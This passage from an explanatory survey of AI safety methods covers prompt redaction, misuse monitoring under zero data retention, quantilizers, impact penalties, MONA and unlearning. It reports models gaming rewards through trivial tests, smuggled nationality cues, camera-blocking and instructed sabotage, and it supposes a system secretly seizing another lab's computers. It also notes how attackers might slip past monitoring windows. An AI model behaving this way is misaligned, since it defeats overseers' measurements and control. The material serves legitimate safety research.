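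These methods protect the inputs to a calculation but not its result. If only two hospitals took part, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Dwork and Naor make the same point about secure computation in general, which can't protect a secret if the result itself reveals it. The hospitals could add noise to the total, but with only 24 patients the noisy total would be useless at ε = 0.1.

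### Placeholders in prompts

For many requests to language models, a much simpler method can separate the facts the model needs from those it doesn't. Suppose a company wants help answering a complaint from a customer, Maria Keller, about a late delivery to Leeds. A program on the company's own computer replaces her name with "PERSON-1" and the city with "PLACE-1", and keeps a list of the replacements. The model writes a reply addressed to PERSON-1, and the program puts the real name back. The model needed to know that a delivery was late and that the same person ordered it and complained, but it didn't need to know who she was.

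This protects her data in other systems as well as the model developer's. As *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) points out, companies often store prompts in their own application logs and on separate debugging platforms, so each prompt can put personal data in several places.

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, measured how such placeholders affect answers. They gave five models 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, with and without placeholders, and restored the original names in the answers before marking them. The models are old, with GPT-4o mini among the strongest, but the pattern is informative:

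- On school science, common sense and following instructions, scores typically fell by less than 5 percentage points.
- On RGB, where a model has to answer questions from retrieved documents, they fell by between 22 and 47 points.
- On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, no model did worse and some improved. Deußer and colleagues suggest that names can prompt a model to recall false associations.

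Scores fell most for the more capable models, and the researchers infer that these models rely more on names. The drop may also be larger because these models started with higher scores, which could fall further.

The results probably overstate how much redacting private data hurts performance. Replacing the names of famous people and places in benchmarks with placeholders keeps a model from using what it learned about them in training. It learned nothing about Maria Keller, so hiding her name removes less useful information.

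In tests with GPT-4o mini, Deußer and colleagues found that replacements that keep people and places distinct did much better than a uniform mark such as "[REDACTED]". With the uniform mark, a reader can't tell whether the person who signed a contract is the one who later disputed it. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no noticeable difference.

*LLM-Redactor* (2026) reports a less favourable result. A small model answered prompts with and without redaction, then judged which answer was better. It preferred the answer to the original prompt in 78% of 50 cases involving personal data and 80% of 50 involving secrets. A different model preferred the answer to the original prompt in 75% of 20 cases involving personal data. The paper calls the loss of quality modest, but a preference rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred answers were. *Redakto* (2026), which presents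 a redaction tool meant for fields such as public administration and healthcare, reports that redacted texts can remain useful for a variety of tasks.

Redaction software also misses some personal details and deletes some information that the task needs. The tool that Deußer and colleagues used finds a little over 91% of personal details, so a redacted letter that originally had 20 would still contain one or two on average. A more cautious tool misses fewer but deletes more that the task needs. *Redacting Personal Data* therefore measures both how many business terms remain and how many personal details the software misses. One example is a program that turns CVs into skill profiles, which would be useless if the software mistook the name of a programming language for a person's name.

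Even if software replaced every name perfectly, the remaining details could still identify people, as they did in the Massachusetts hospital data. "PERSON-1, chancellor of Germany from 2005 to 2021" is clearly Angela Merkel. Removing the office and the dates would hide her identity, but then a model couldn't answer a question about her policies. A model also can't choose a dose for a patient without her age, weight and other illnesses, which may be enough to identify her in a small town. Placeholders avoid this loss only when the task depends on how people and events are related, not on the identifying facts themselves.

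### When detecting misuse requires stored conversations

Some customers want the developer to keep no copy of their conversations (zero data retention). This conflicts with another safeguard, because developers look for misuse in stored conversations. An attacker can split an operation across many sessions and accounts so that each request looks harmless. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Differential privacy can't resolve the conflict, because monitoring is meant to single out one user or account.

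Anthropic at first put detection ahead of privacy. On June 9, 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered its most capable models, under the rules in its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Customers with zero data retention had to accept this or use older models. Many in regulated industries found it difficult to accept, partly because they would have had to notify their own customers and change contracts.

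In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* presented a design meant to satisfy both sides. Conversations are stored in the customer's own cloud account and encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. If they find something, they alert the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. This matters to banks and law firms, whose staff are cleared to see material that outsiders may not.

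The design works because the warning a security team needs doesn't have to contain the conversation that caused it. In the public beta, which began in November, the alerts contain neither prompts nor answers, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some eligible customers can use the models with zero data retention until they move to the new system. Anthropic still checks their individual requests, but for now it has largely given up looking for patterns across their sessions.

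It is uncertain how much the new system will catch. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic hasn't said how long the window is, so outsiders can't judge whether an attacker could escape detection by working slowly. Customers also have to find people to handle the alerts, which offer no protection if nobody reads them.

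The problem is harder when the customer is the one misusing the model. Alerting a bank makes sense when a thief is using its account, but alerting a criminal company about its own attacks would only warn it to be more careful. Whoever controls the storage might also be able to delete or alter the records before the analysis. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system in which OpenAI also receives a signal with the type and severity of the suspected misuse, and can act on it. This reveals slightly more about the customer, but it seems worthwhile because otherwise the response to an alert may depend entirely on the suspect.

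The customer has to trust software that still reads every conversation in the window. The customer's encryption keys keep Anthropic's staff out, but the customer can't use them to check what the automated systems do with the text. Anthropic also promises not to train its classifiers on these conversations, so if the system mistakes a bank's routine security test for an attack, Anthropic can't use that conversation to prevent the same false alarm at another bank.

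## Limits on how hard a system optimises and how much it changes

Permissions and redaction control what a system can reach and what it knows. A developer can instead limit how hard the system pursues its goal, or how much it changes its environment along the way. These limits are meant to reduce the damage from goals that are slightly wrong. They do little against misuse, because a malicious user is usually satisfied with an ordinary attack.

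People rarely write down everything they want, so the goals they give a system are slightly wrong. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives several examples. A program playing a boat-racing game maximised its score by circling through the same bonus instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures meant to evolve a fast walk grew large legs and fell over. Points and speed are decent measures of success as long as a system tries only ordinary methods, but they fail once it searches hard enough to find strange ones. A less thorough search would avoid these failures, but it would also miss strange methods that work very well.

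### Sampling from the best ordinary actions

Suppose a company asks an AI system for a plan to cut its electricity bill. Most plans that its engineers might propose are harmless, but one in a million saves a fortune by switching off the cooling in a chemical store. A system that maximises savings will find that plan and choose it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces. It works in three steps:

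1. The developer picks a trusted distribution D of actions, such as the plans the engineers would propose, each with its probability.
2. The system ranks these actions by how well it expects them to score.
3. It picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping the proportions they have in D.

The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under D, and the quantilizer scales this up to 1. It therefore multiplies the probability of each by at most 1/q and never chooses the rest. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses it, then

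Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

So the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If one in a million of the engineers' plans is harmful and q is one in a thousand, the quantilizer chooses a harmful plan at most one time in a thousand. The risk is that high only if all the harmful plans are among the top scorers. If harm is unrelated to the score, the risk stays at one in a million.

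The developer needs to know only how often the engineers would propose a harmful plan, not which plans are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other method does better with this information. When any action might be the harmful one, the bound holds only if no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. The best method within that limit is to make the top-scoring actions as likely as it allows.

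The company can get the same bound by simply drawing 1,000 plans from the trusted distribution and taking the best, because the chance that any of them is harmful is at most 1,000 in a million. Choosing one plan from 1,000 gives the system about 10 bits of influence, much like the low-bandwidth oracle. For a much smaller q, drawing enough plans takes too long, and training quantilizers is an open problem, according to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

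### Which good actions drop out

The inequality limits brilliant plans as well as harmful ones. With q at one in a thousand, the quantilizer has at most a 10% chance of choosing a plan that the engineers would propose one time in 10,000. Inventions are even less likely to be chosen because they combine several unusual ideas. If an invention needs ten independent choices, each of which an engineer would make one time in 100, the probability of an engineer proposing it is 10⁻²⁰, and the quantilizer will almost never choose it.

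The developer could lower q to reach rarer plans, but once q is as small as the trusted distribution's rate of harm, the bound allows a 100% probability of harm and guarantees nothing. A quantilizer can therefore reliably choose a good plan and keep some guarantee only if the trusted distribution produces that plan more often than it produces harm. The developer can avoid some of the loss by recruiting more inventive engineers or having someone remove dangerous proposals before the system ranks them, but this won't recover ideas that no trusted person would have had.

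The method is also weak over long series of decisions, as MIRI acknowledges. If a system makes 20 decisions and uses q = 1/2 for each, a harmful combination of decisions can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Applying a single q to the whole series avoids this but leaves the system much less freedom in each decision.

The developer also has to know how often the trusted distribution causes harm, and good average results can hide this. Suppose one in a thousand of a trader's deals earns 1,000 more than its score indicates, and another one in a thousand earns 1,000 less. The two cancel out, so the trader's average record looks fine. But if the losing deal has the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 will choose it every time. Carey shows that a good average record supports a guarantee only if there is a limit on how much good the score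 can leave out. Without a limit on either the good or the harm it can leave out, only plain imitation of the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately flawed scores. For example, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, although the real aim was to keep moving. Ordinary optimisers exploited the flaw in all three games, and quantilizers did better. Imitating all the human demonstrations did somewhat better still in two of the games, but in the hopping game a quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation. According to the theory, quantilizers should have done best in a pinball game, the only one where the guarantee applied. The experiments are good evidence against unrestrained optimisation of a bad score, but weak evidence that quantilizers are better than imitation.

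Developers of language models already use a looser limit. When they train a model on people's ratings, they often penalise it for drifting from its earlier behaviour. They usually measure drift as the average of log₂(new probability / old probability) over the model's outputs, which can stay small even when a rare output becomes much more common. With a drift of 1 bit, an output that used to appear one time in a million can appear more than 6% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 also drifts by 1 bit, but it can at most double that output's probability.

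### Penalties for changing the world

Another approach penalises a system for side effects without limiting how hard it searches. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the aim as getting a system to do its task and "do nothing else", which they note is hard to define formally.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give such penalties a common form. At each step the system receives

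r − β d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If a robot can save a second by walking through a vase, the penalty should outweigh the second. If its task is to make an omelette, the reward should outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs.

Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, relative reachability, counts the options the system has destroyed. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the system is already in state y when it starts from x, less than 1 if getting there takes time, and 0 if it is impossible. With n possible states y, the measure is

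d = (1/n) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

A room with two vases, each intact or broken, has four possible states. If we ignore how long changes take, the robot can reach all four while both vases are intact. After it breaks one, it can reach only two, so the relative reachability penalty is 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75. A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot can restore the baseline, gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so a robot that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other. Relative reachability has a milder form of this flaw, because each further broken vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before.

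Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and co-authors introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), measures changes in what the system could achieve if it had other goals. The designer picks m auxiliary reward functions. If Vᵢ is the most reward of kind i that the system could collect from a given state, the measure is

d = (1/m) Σ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|.

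Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses in a system's ability to earn auxiliary rewards, so it discourages the system from acquiring money or computers it doesn't need. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method produced cautious but effective behaviour in small simulated worlds even when the auxiliary rewards were random. Random rewards can work because control over resources affects a system's ability to pursue almost any goal.

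### What to compare the world with

The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure, since an obvious baseline can make a system behave worse.

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The system stops other people from changing things. In a sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
| The world if the system had never done anything | The system undoes its own good work. It earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back to break |
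| The world if the system had done nothing in the latest step | The penalty misses delayed harm, such as putting a vase on a belt that will break it later, unless the designer also simulates what happens next |

Krakovna and colleagues tried combinations of baselines and measures in grid worlds. Only relative reachability and attainable utility, paired with the stepwise baseline and a simulation of later effects, avoided all the faults they tested for. They regard avoiding these faults as a bare minimum for a safe and useful system. The worlds were small enough for a program to learn a value for every state, which is impossible for an office or a city.

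A bigger difficulty is that the task may require a large change. A cure for a common disease alters how long millions of people live and what they can do, so any of these measures would give it a huge penalty. Suppose the cure is worth 100 units of reward and changes the world by 50. The system will produce it only if β is below 2. Suppose also that secretly taking over another laboratory's computers would let the system finish slightly sooner, earning 1 extra unit of reward and changing the world by a further 0.4. Only a β above 2.5 prevents that. No value of β allows the cure and prevents the takeover, because the penalty depends on the size of a change and not on whether anybody wanted it.

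### Setting the penalty automatically

Later work has moved from grid worlds to language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that attainable utility preservation requires calculating the best possible result for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to set the weight of the penalty, and guarantees nothing about the rate of harm. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models. The system picks the action a with the highest value of

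U(a) − λ Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|,

where U(a) is the system's own score for the action, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious default. After each action, the weight λ rises by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α at 5%, a harmless action lowers λ by 0.05η and a fully harmful one raises it by 0.95η, so λ settles where one action in 20 does harm. Overman and Bayati prove that average harm ends up at or below α in any sequence of situations, provided the default is harmless and the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it.

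They measured the downside in a text adventure game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each watching for a different kind of ethical violation.

| Setting | Rate of avoidable violations | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious default | 0% | 35.0 |
| α = 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| α = 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| α = 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
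| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest setting removed about 40% of the violations without visible loss of reward, while the strictest eliminated most of what the system could gain over the default. These figures are averages of ten runs of one game, and the runs varied a lot. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 also judged what counted as a violation.

The loss was larger on real programming problems, where the researchers had instructed the stronger model to sabotage about half of its most thorough solutions. The model solved 29% of the problems without oversight, while the cautious default solved 12%, or 14.3% with a tolerated sabotage rate of 5%. With a perfect detector of sabotage, the system could have kept the honest solutions and solved about 20%, assuming honest and sabotaged solutions work equally often. Better overseers could therefore recover roughly a third of the loss.

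Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It becomes stricter only after something has gone wrong, so it doesn't help with harms that can happen only once, which were the original reason for limiting a system's impact.

### Getting large benefits from low-impact systems

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) looks for ways to let a powerful system have one large, wanted effect while a penalty prevents all others. The system maximises U = u − μR, where u is its score for the task, R is its impact and μ is the weight of the penalty. To find R, the system compares the world as it is with a world in which nobody ever turned it on. It could do this by predicting billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, some of which would almost certainly change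 if the system took over the world.

Armstrong and Levinstein think it is unsafe to start with a very high μ and lower it until the system does something. A single reduction might take the system from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may even be no safe value of μ, because news that the AI had acted could influence economic policy or the development of later systems. They propose three other ways to get useful work from such a system, and finding a cure for a disease is a good test of each.

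The simplest approach is to exempt the system's message to its operators from the penalty. The system then compares the world in which it sent the message with one in which a random process sent the same message. Everything that follows from the message happens in both worlds, so the system can send the formula for a cure or a poison without a penalty. The penalty still blocks other routes of influence, such as breaking into computers, but the operators face all the problems of using an oracle.

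A stricter method exempts only the task's success from the limit on impact. Suppose the system recommends one of 1,000 shares, and the operators announce afterwards whether it outperformed the others. The system has to keep its impact low compared with a world in which a random recommendation happened to be right, a 1 in 1,000 chance. It may make a correct recommendation much more likely, but the result should look like ordinary luck. This would work for the cure if chemists had already narrowed the search to 1,000 compounds. If they had no candidates, a random formula would have practically no chance of success, and a world in which one worked would be too strange to serve as a safe comparison. Like the quantilizer, the method is much better at choosing among existing options than at inventing new ones.

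One proposal divides the task between two systems, Alice and Bob. An asteroid is approaching, and people need two coordinates to aim a laser at it. Alice calculates one and Bob the other. Each is designed to choose its output based only on what would happen if the other had never been switched on. In that case the laser would miss, so a correct coordinate would have little impact, and the limit on impact doesn't stop either system from providing one. When people combine the two coordinates, they hit the asteroid.

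Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that this fails if Alice and Bob can observe each other, because each would then have to act on an assumption it knows to be false. The method has another problem when the task is to find a cure. If Alice and Bob each supply half of a drug's formula, neither half does anything alone, so neither system receives a penalty for the side effects of the whole drug. The method is safe for the laser because people know exactly what correct coordinates are and what will happen when they use them. For a new drug, they would have to find out separately whether the formula is correct and what it does, for example through clinical trials.

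### Training for one step at a time

A developer can also limit how far ahead training rewards a system for planning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that lead to reward, including reward that arrives many steps later. It may therefore learn an early step whose only purpose is to make later cheating possible. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their method, from Google DeepMind, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training favours the action that maximises

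immediate reward + expected later rewards.

MONA favours the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how much the action will help later. The system can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer. Training then gives it no incentive to prepare a trick for later, even one that the overseer would never notice.

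Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The overseer checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that bad programs could pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. Limiting optimisation can therefore make a system more useful when the reward is faulty.

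In another task, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English teacher with identical finances. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

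The third task was a grid world in which a program could block a camera and collect its reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirms from the published data that ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases. With MONA and ideal approval, the program never cheated and did what the designers intended in 99.9% of cases.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that just recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. The approval also has to be independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten loan applications, the smuggling returned.

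### Plans the overseer can't foresee

Suppose an action loses 1 point now and makes a gain of 10 points possible later. If the overseer understands this and gives the action an approval of 10, the total is 9 and the system learns to take it. If the overseer doesn't see the point and gives it 0, the total is −1 and the system learns to avoid it. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this loss with "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and understood how good it was only after the game, so a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

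Better overseers reduce this loss. They can approve steps they wouldn't have thought of themselves, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. They can ask the system to explain its reasons, although this also rewards it for being persuasive. They can consult a research team or a prediction market, but a market might rate a step highly because traders have spotted the hidden trick and expect it to work. At the extreme, an overseer could carry out the whole plan and base approval on the result, which is ordinary training. But overseers don't have to be perfect. In the grid world, training over a somewhat longer horizon made up for inaccurate approval, and cheating returned only when the horizon was too long.

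In realistic settings, approval will often have to come from another trained model. Heath tried this in the grid world, using simple models that estimated how likely each step was to belong to intended behaviour or to cheating. The best version never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This result provides little evidence about MONA, because the program was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and, as Heath points out, a program that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat.

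Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA, because the harm those systems could do was limited and the method might reduce their performance. They recommended it for cases where people can't trust their measurements of the outcome and can't tolerate even rare disguised failures.

This condition makes the loss smaller than Move 37 suggests. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so developers can safely reward a move that nobody understands. The same is true of a formal proof that a machine can check, as long as the system works in a sandbox and can't tamper with the checker. Developers can let a system search for surprising strategies in such fields and save the stricter training for work where measures of success are unreliable. The loss remains in fields such as medicine and business strategy, where a plan can be both surprising and hard to evaluate.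 If overseers in these fields can't follow the reasons for a step, they can't safely distinguish a good but surprising step, like Move 37, from a way of cheating, like blocking a camera.

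## Unlearning: removing knowledge from a trained model

A system that optimises less hard still retains everything it learned in training, so a malicious user can still ask it for help. Unlearning is an attempt to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, usually because training a new one without the relevant data would cost too much.

### What true unlearning would remove

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, define success by comparison with a retrained model. The forget set is the data whose influence should go, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Unlearning succeeds if the changed model is indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Training involves chance, so the comparison is between the probabilities of ending up with one model or another. One common version resembles differential privacy.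 For every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with the two models swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the closer the match.

So if the forget set contributed to a useful ability, true unlearning has to remove that ability too, to the extent that the retrained model would lack it. Yoon, Jun and No give the example of a company that trains its model on another company's worked solutions to maths problems without permission, and later has to unlearn them. If the model refuses those problems but is still better at maths than it was before training on the solutions, it has not unlearned the data. But if the retain set contains the same facts in other documents, the retrained model would still learn them, so the unlearned model should retain them.

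Suppose a developer puts ten papers about a dangerous virus in the forget set. If a hundred other documents repeat their contents, the model will be just as dangerous after perfect unlearning. Perfect unlearning will also make the model a worse research assistant if the ten papers taught it something about designing experiments. The developer wants a model that lacks certain knowledge, wherever it came from, and keeps everything else.

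Most methods called unlearning aim at this different goal, and most of them suppress knowledge without removing it. They make certain answers unlikely, scramble the model's internal states, replace one fact with another, or teach the model to refuse. Researchers then usually count how many questions about the forget set the model still answers correctly. A model that refuses every such question gets a perfect score, although a model retrained without the forget set would try to answer and sometimes be partly right. Further training is a better test, because a retrained model has to learn the missing material from scratch, while a model that only suppresses it may recover it quickly.

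One objection is that a model is safe enough if it never gives the answer. Yoon, Jun and No accept this where the only risk is that a user reads an answer. That standard is reasonable for a model that stays on its developer's computers, but poor for an open-weight model, because anyone can train it further.

### A test of hazardous knowledge

Research on removing dangerous knowledge from models relies heavily on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it. The Center for AI Safety's announcement of the test refers to a White House executive order that had warned about language models helping people develop biological, cyber and chemical weapons. Laboratories and governments were already building tests for this risk, but those tests were private and covered only a few kinds of misuse. WMDP is public and has 1,273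 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry (*ICCU*, 2026). Researchers usually pair it with MMLU, an exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, to see what else a model has lost.

The questions cover knowledge that comes before or alongside the dangerous part, because Li and colleagues left out anything too sensitive to publish. As a result, many of them ask for useful facts. *SciHazard* (2026) quotes one that asks at what concentration prolonged exposure to phosgene, a toxic gas, becomes dangerous, which a safety officer at a chemical plant needs to know. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn the chemistry part, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

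Later work has found weaknesses in WMDP. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three models the biology answer options without the questions, and all three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions. Those 405 measure skill at guessing from the wording, so the paper recommends using only the other 868. *SciHazard* objects that WMDP tests only whether a model can recall hazardous knowledge. A low score also doesn't show what caused it, and Yoon, Jun and No class WMDP as a measure of suppression.

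WMDP is still in use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's safety framework that relies on it to measure hazardous knowledge and to test unlearning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, gives its model's chemistry score and sensibly explains that the score reflects knowledge, not the strength of any safeguard.

### How representation misdirection works

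Li and colleagues also proposed a method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). A language model turns each token (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and revises that list in one layer after another. RMU scrambles the state when the text is about the forbidden subject:

1. The developer collects hazardous texts as the forget set and harmless texts as the retain set.
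2. A program picks a random direction u, of length 1, and a size c. Both stay fixed.
3. Training adjusts the weights in a few of the model's layers to make the following loss as small as possible.

L = average over forget tokens of ‖h − c·u‖² + α × average over retain tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is the state in the changed model, h₀ is the original model's state for the same token, and α sets the weight of the retain set. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes these targets in detail. The first term pushes the state of every hazardous token towards the same random point. Later layers then receive states that have little to do with the text's content, so they can't produce a sensible answer. The second term keeps the states for harmless text where they were.

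The method runs into trouble when the two kinds of text look alike to the model. Suppose a token in a vaccine paper and a token in a weapons manual have the same original state h₀ and are equally common. The changed layers must give both the same new state, and the loss is smallest when that state is

(c·u + αh₀) / (1 + α).

No choice of α makes the model forget the manual while sparing the vaccine paper. With α = 1, the state moves halfway to the random point, which damages the paper as much as the manual. With α = 99, it moves 1% of the way, and the model forgets almost nothing.

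*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes the related criticism that RMU disturbs the internal states regardless of which features the two kinds of text share. It is also hard to check what RMU has done. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out that nobody can read the change from the model's weights.

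### Entanglement

Virology shows why the overlap is so large. A vaccine researcher has to know how a virus enters cells, which parts the immune system recognises, how it changes over time and how to grow it in a laboratory. Someone who wanted to turn the virus into a weapon would need most of the same facts. Removing these shared facts makes the model useless for vaccine work, but if the developer keeps them, a would-be attacker loses only the relatively few facts that serve no other purpose.

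The way models store knowledge makes this worse. Ronchetti (2026) explains in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* that harmless and harmful texts in such a field use the same vocabulary, so a model's early layers treat them alike. Ronchetti adds that models store more features than they have dimensions, as in Young's account of the alignment tax, so changing one feature can disturb unrelated ones. Removing facts that harmless and harmful uses share unavoidably harms both, but the additional damage from shared storage varies by method.

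An average over the whole retain set can hide both. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the retain set into "adjacent" data, closely related to the forget set, and "remote" data. In one experiment, a program sorted pictures into 20 groups such as "fish", each made up of five kinds. The researchers made it forget aquarium fish and measured its accuracy on new pictures.

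| Method | Aquarium fish (should fall) | The other four kinds of fish | The other 95 kinds of picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| More training on the retain set | 62.3% | 77.8% | 83.9% |
| SCRUB | 7.0% | 54.8% | 75.4% |
| DELETE | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

DELETE, an earlier unlearning method, made the program forget nearly all fish. Yet the program's average accuracy on the 99 kinds of picture it was supposed to keep fell only from 85% to about 79%, so someone who looked only at the average might accept the result.

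Cheng and colleagues work in two stages. They first raise the program's error on aquarium fish while holding its error on the remote data steady, and allow its error on the other fish to rise. They then retrain it on the other fish, but remove from each training step any part that would change the average error on aquarium fish or on the remote data. However, an average can stay the same while the individual errors change. If the errors on two pictures go from 5 and 5 to 0 and 10, the average is unchanged, but the program now recognises the first picture. The second stage therefore also penalises changes in how the errors are spread out.

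The result for fish shows that almost all of DELETE's damage was avoidable. The method did less well on photographs of faces, where the forget set and the adjacent data differed only in whether a person was young or wore glasses. It reduced accuracy on the forget set from 81% to 25%, but also reduced accuracy on the adjacent data from 90% to 75%.

### When forgetting has to hurt

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, derive a measure of when forgetting must cost useful performance. Training changes a model's weights in small steps. For any set of data, the gradient is the direction of change that raises the model's error on that data fastest. If g_f is the gradient for the forget set and g_r the gradient for the retain set, the hardness of unlearning is their dot product,

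κ = g_r · g_f.

When κ is large and positive, a step that makes the model worse on the forget set tends to make it worse on the retain set too.

Suppose that each step can have a length of at most R and must raise the error on the forget set by at least Q. The error on the retain set then has to rise as well exactly when

κ > √(‖g_r‖²‖g_f‖² − Q²‖g_r‖²/R²).

This is easier to read as a condition on the angle θ between the two gradients. Let q be the required forgetting as a fraction of the most that one step could achieve, so q = Q/(R‖g_f‖). The retain set must suffer when

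cos θ > √(1 − q²).

If cos θ is 0.9, a developer who insists on 60% of the fastest possible forgetting has to damage the retain set, because the threshold at that speed is 0.8. At 40%, the threshold is 0.92, so the developer can avoid the damage by accepting slower forgetting. The damage is unavoidable at every speed only when the gradients point in exactly the same direction, as they do if the forget and retain sets are identical.

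Experiments by Chen and colleagues fit this. As they made the forget set in image tests more like the retain set, the estimated hardness rose almost in proportion (a correlation of 0.99). Faster forgetting took fewer rounds of training but reduced performance more. For the language model Llama 2, the average hardness was 0.00061 when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forget set and 0.00040 when it didn't. With their own algorithm, which adjusts each step to the hardness, the model still forgot the forget set and improved on the retain set in both cases.

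The measure describes only the next small step. Hardness rises as unlearning goes on and the harmless directions run out, so the formula is more useful for deciding when to stop than for predicting how much the whole process will harm the knowledge the model should retain. It also uses the average gradient of the retain set. Vaccine research may be a tiny part of that set, so a developer who wants to preserve it should calculate its hardness separately.

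### What current methods forget, and what they cost

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six unlearning methods on three language models, using facts about the world and the Harry Potter books. They asked about each forgotten fact both directly and through questions that need several steps of reasoning. For example, a model that has forgotten a person's country of citizenship might still output the continent that country is on. They also tried to recover the forgotten answers without giving the models new information.

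No method managed to remove knowledge thoroughly, prevent its recovery and also leave the model's reasoning intact. With Llama 3.1 and the facts about the world, RMU kept 99.2% of the model's score on a set of reasoning problems but failed to remove the knowledge, and up to 76% of the answers it had suppressed came back. PALU reached 93.0% on the researchers' measure of forgetting, and at most 13% of its suppressed answers came back, but the model kept only 49.9% of its reasoning score. The 93.0% may also overstate PALU's forgetting, since a breakdown by type of question for the same model puts it between −26% and 81%, where a negative figure means that the model answered better than before.

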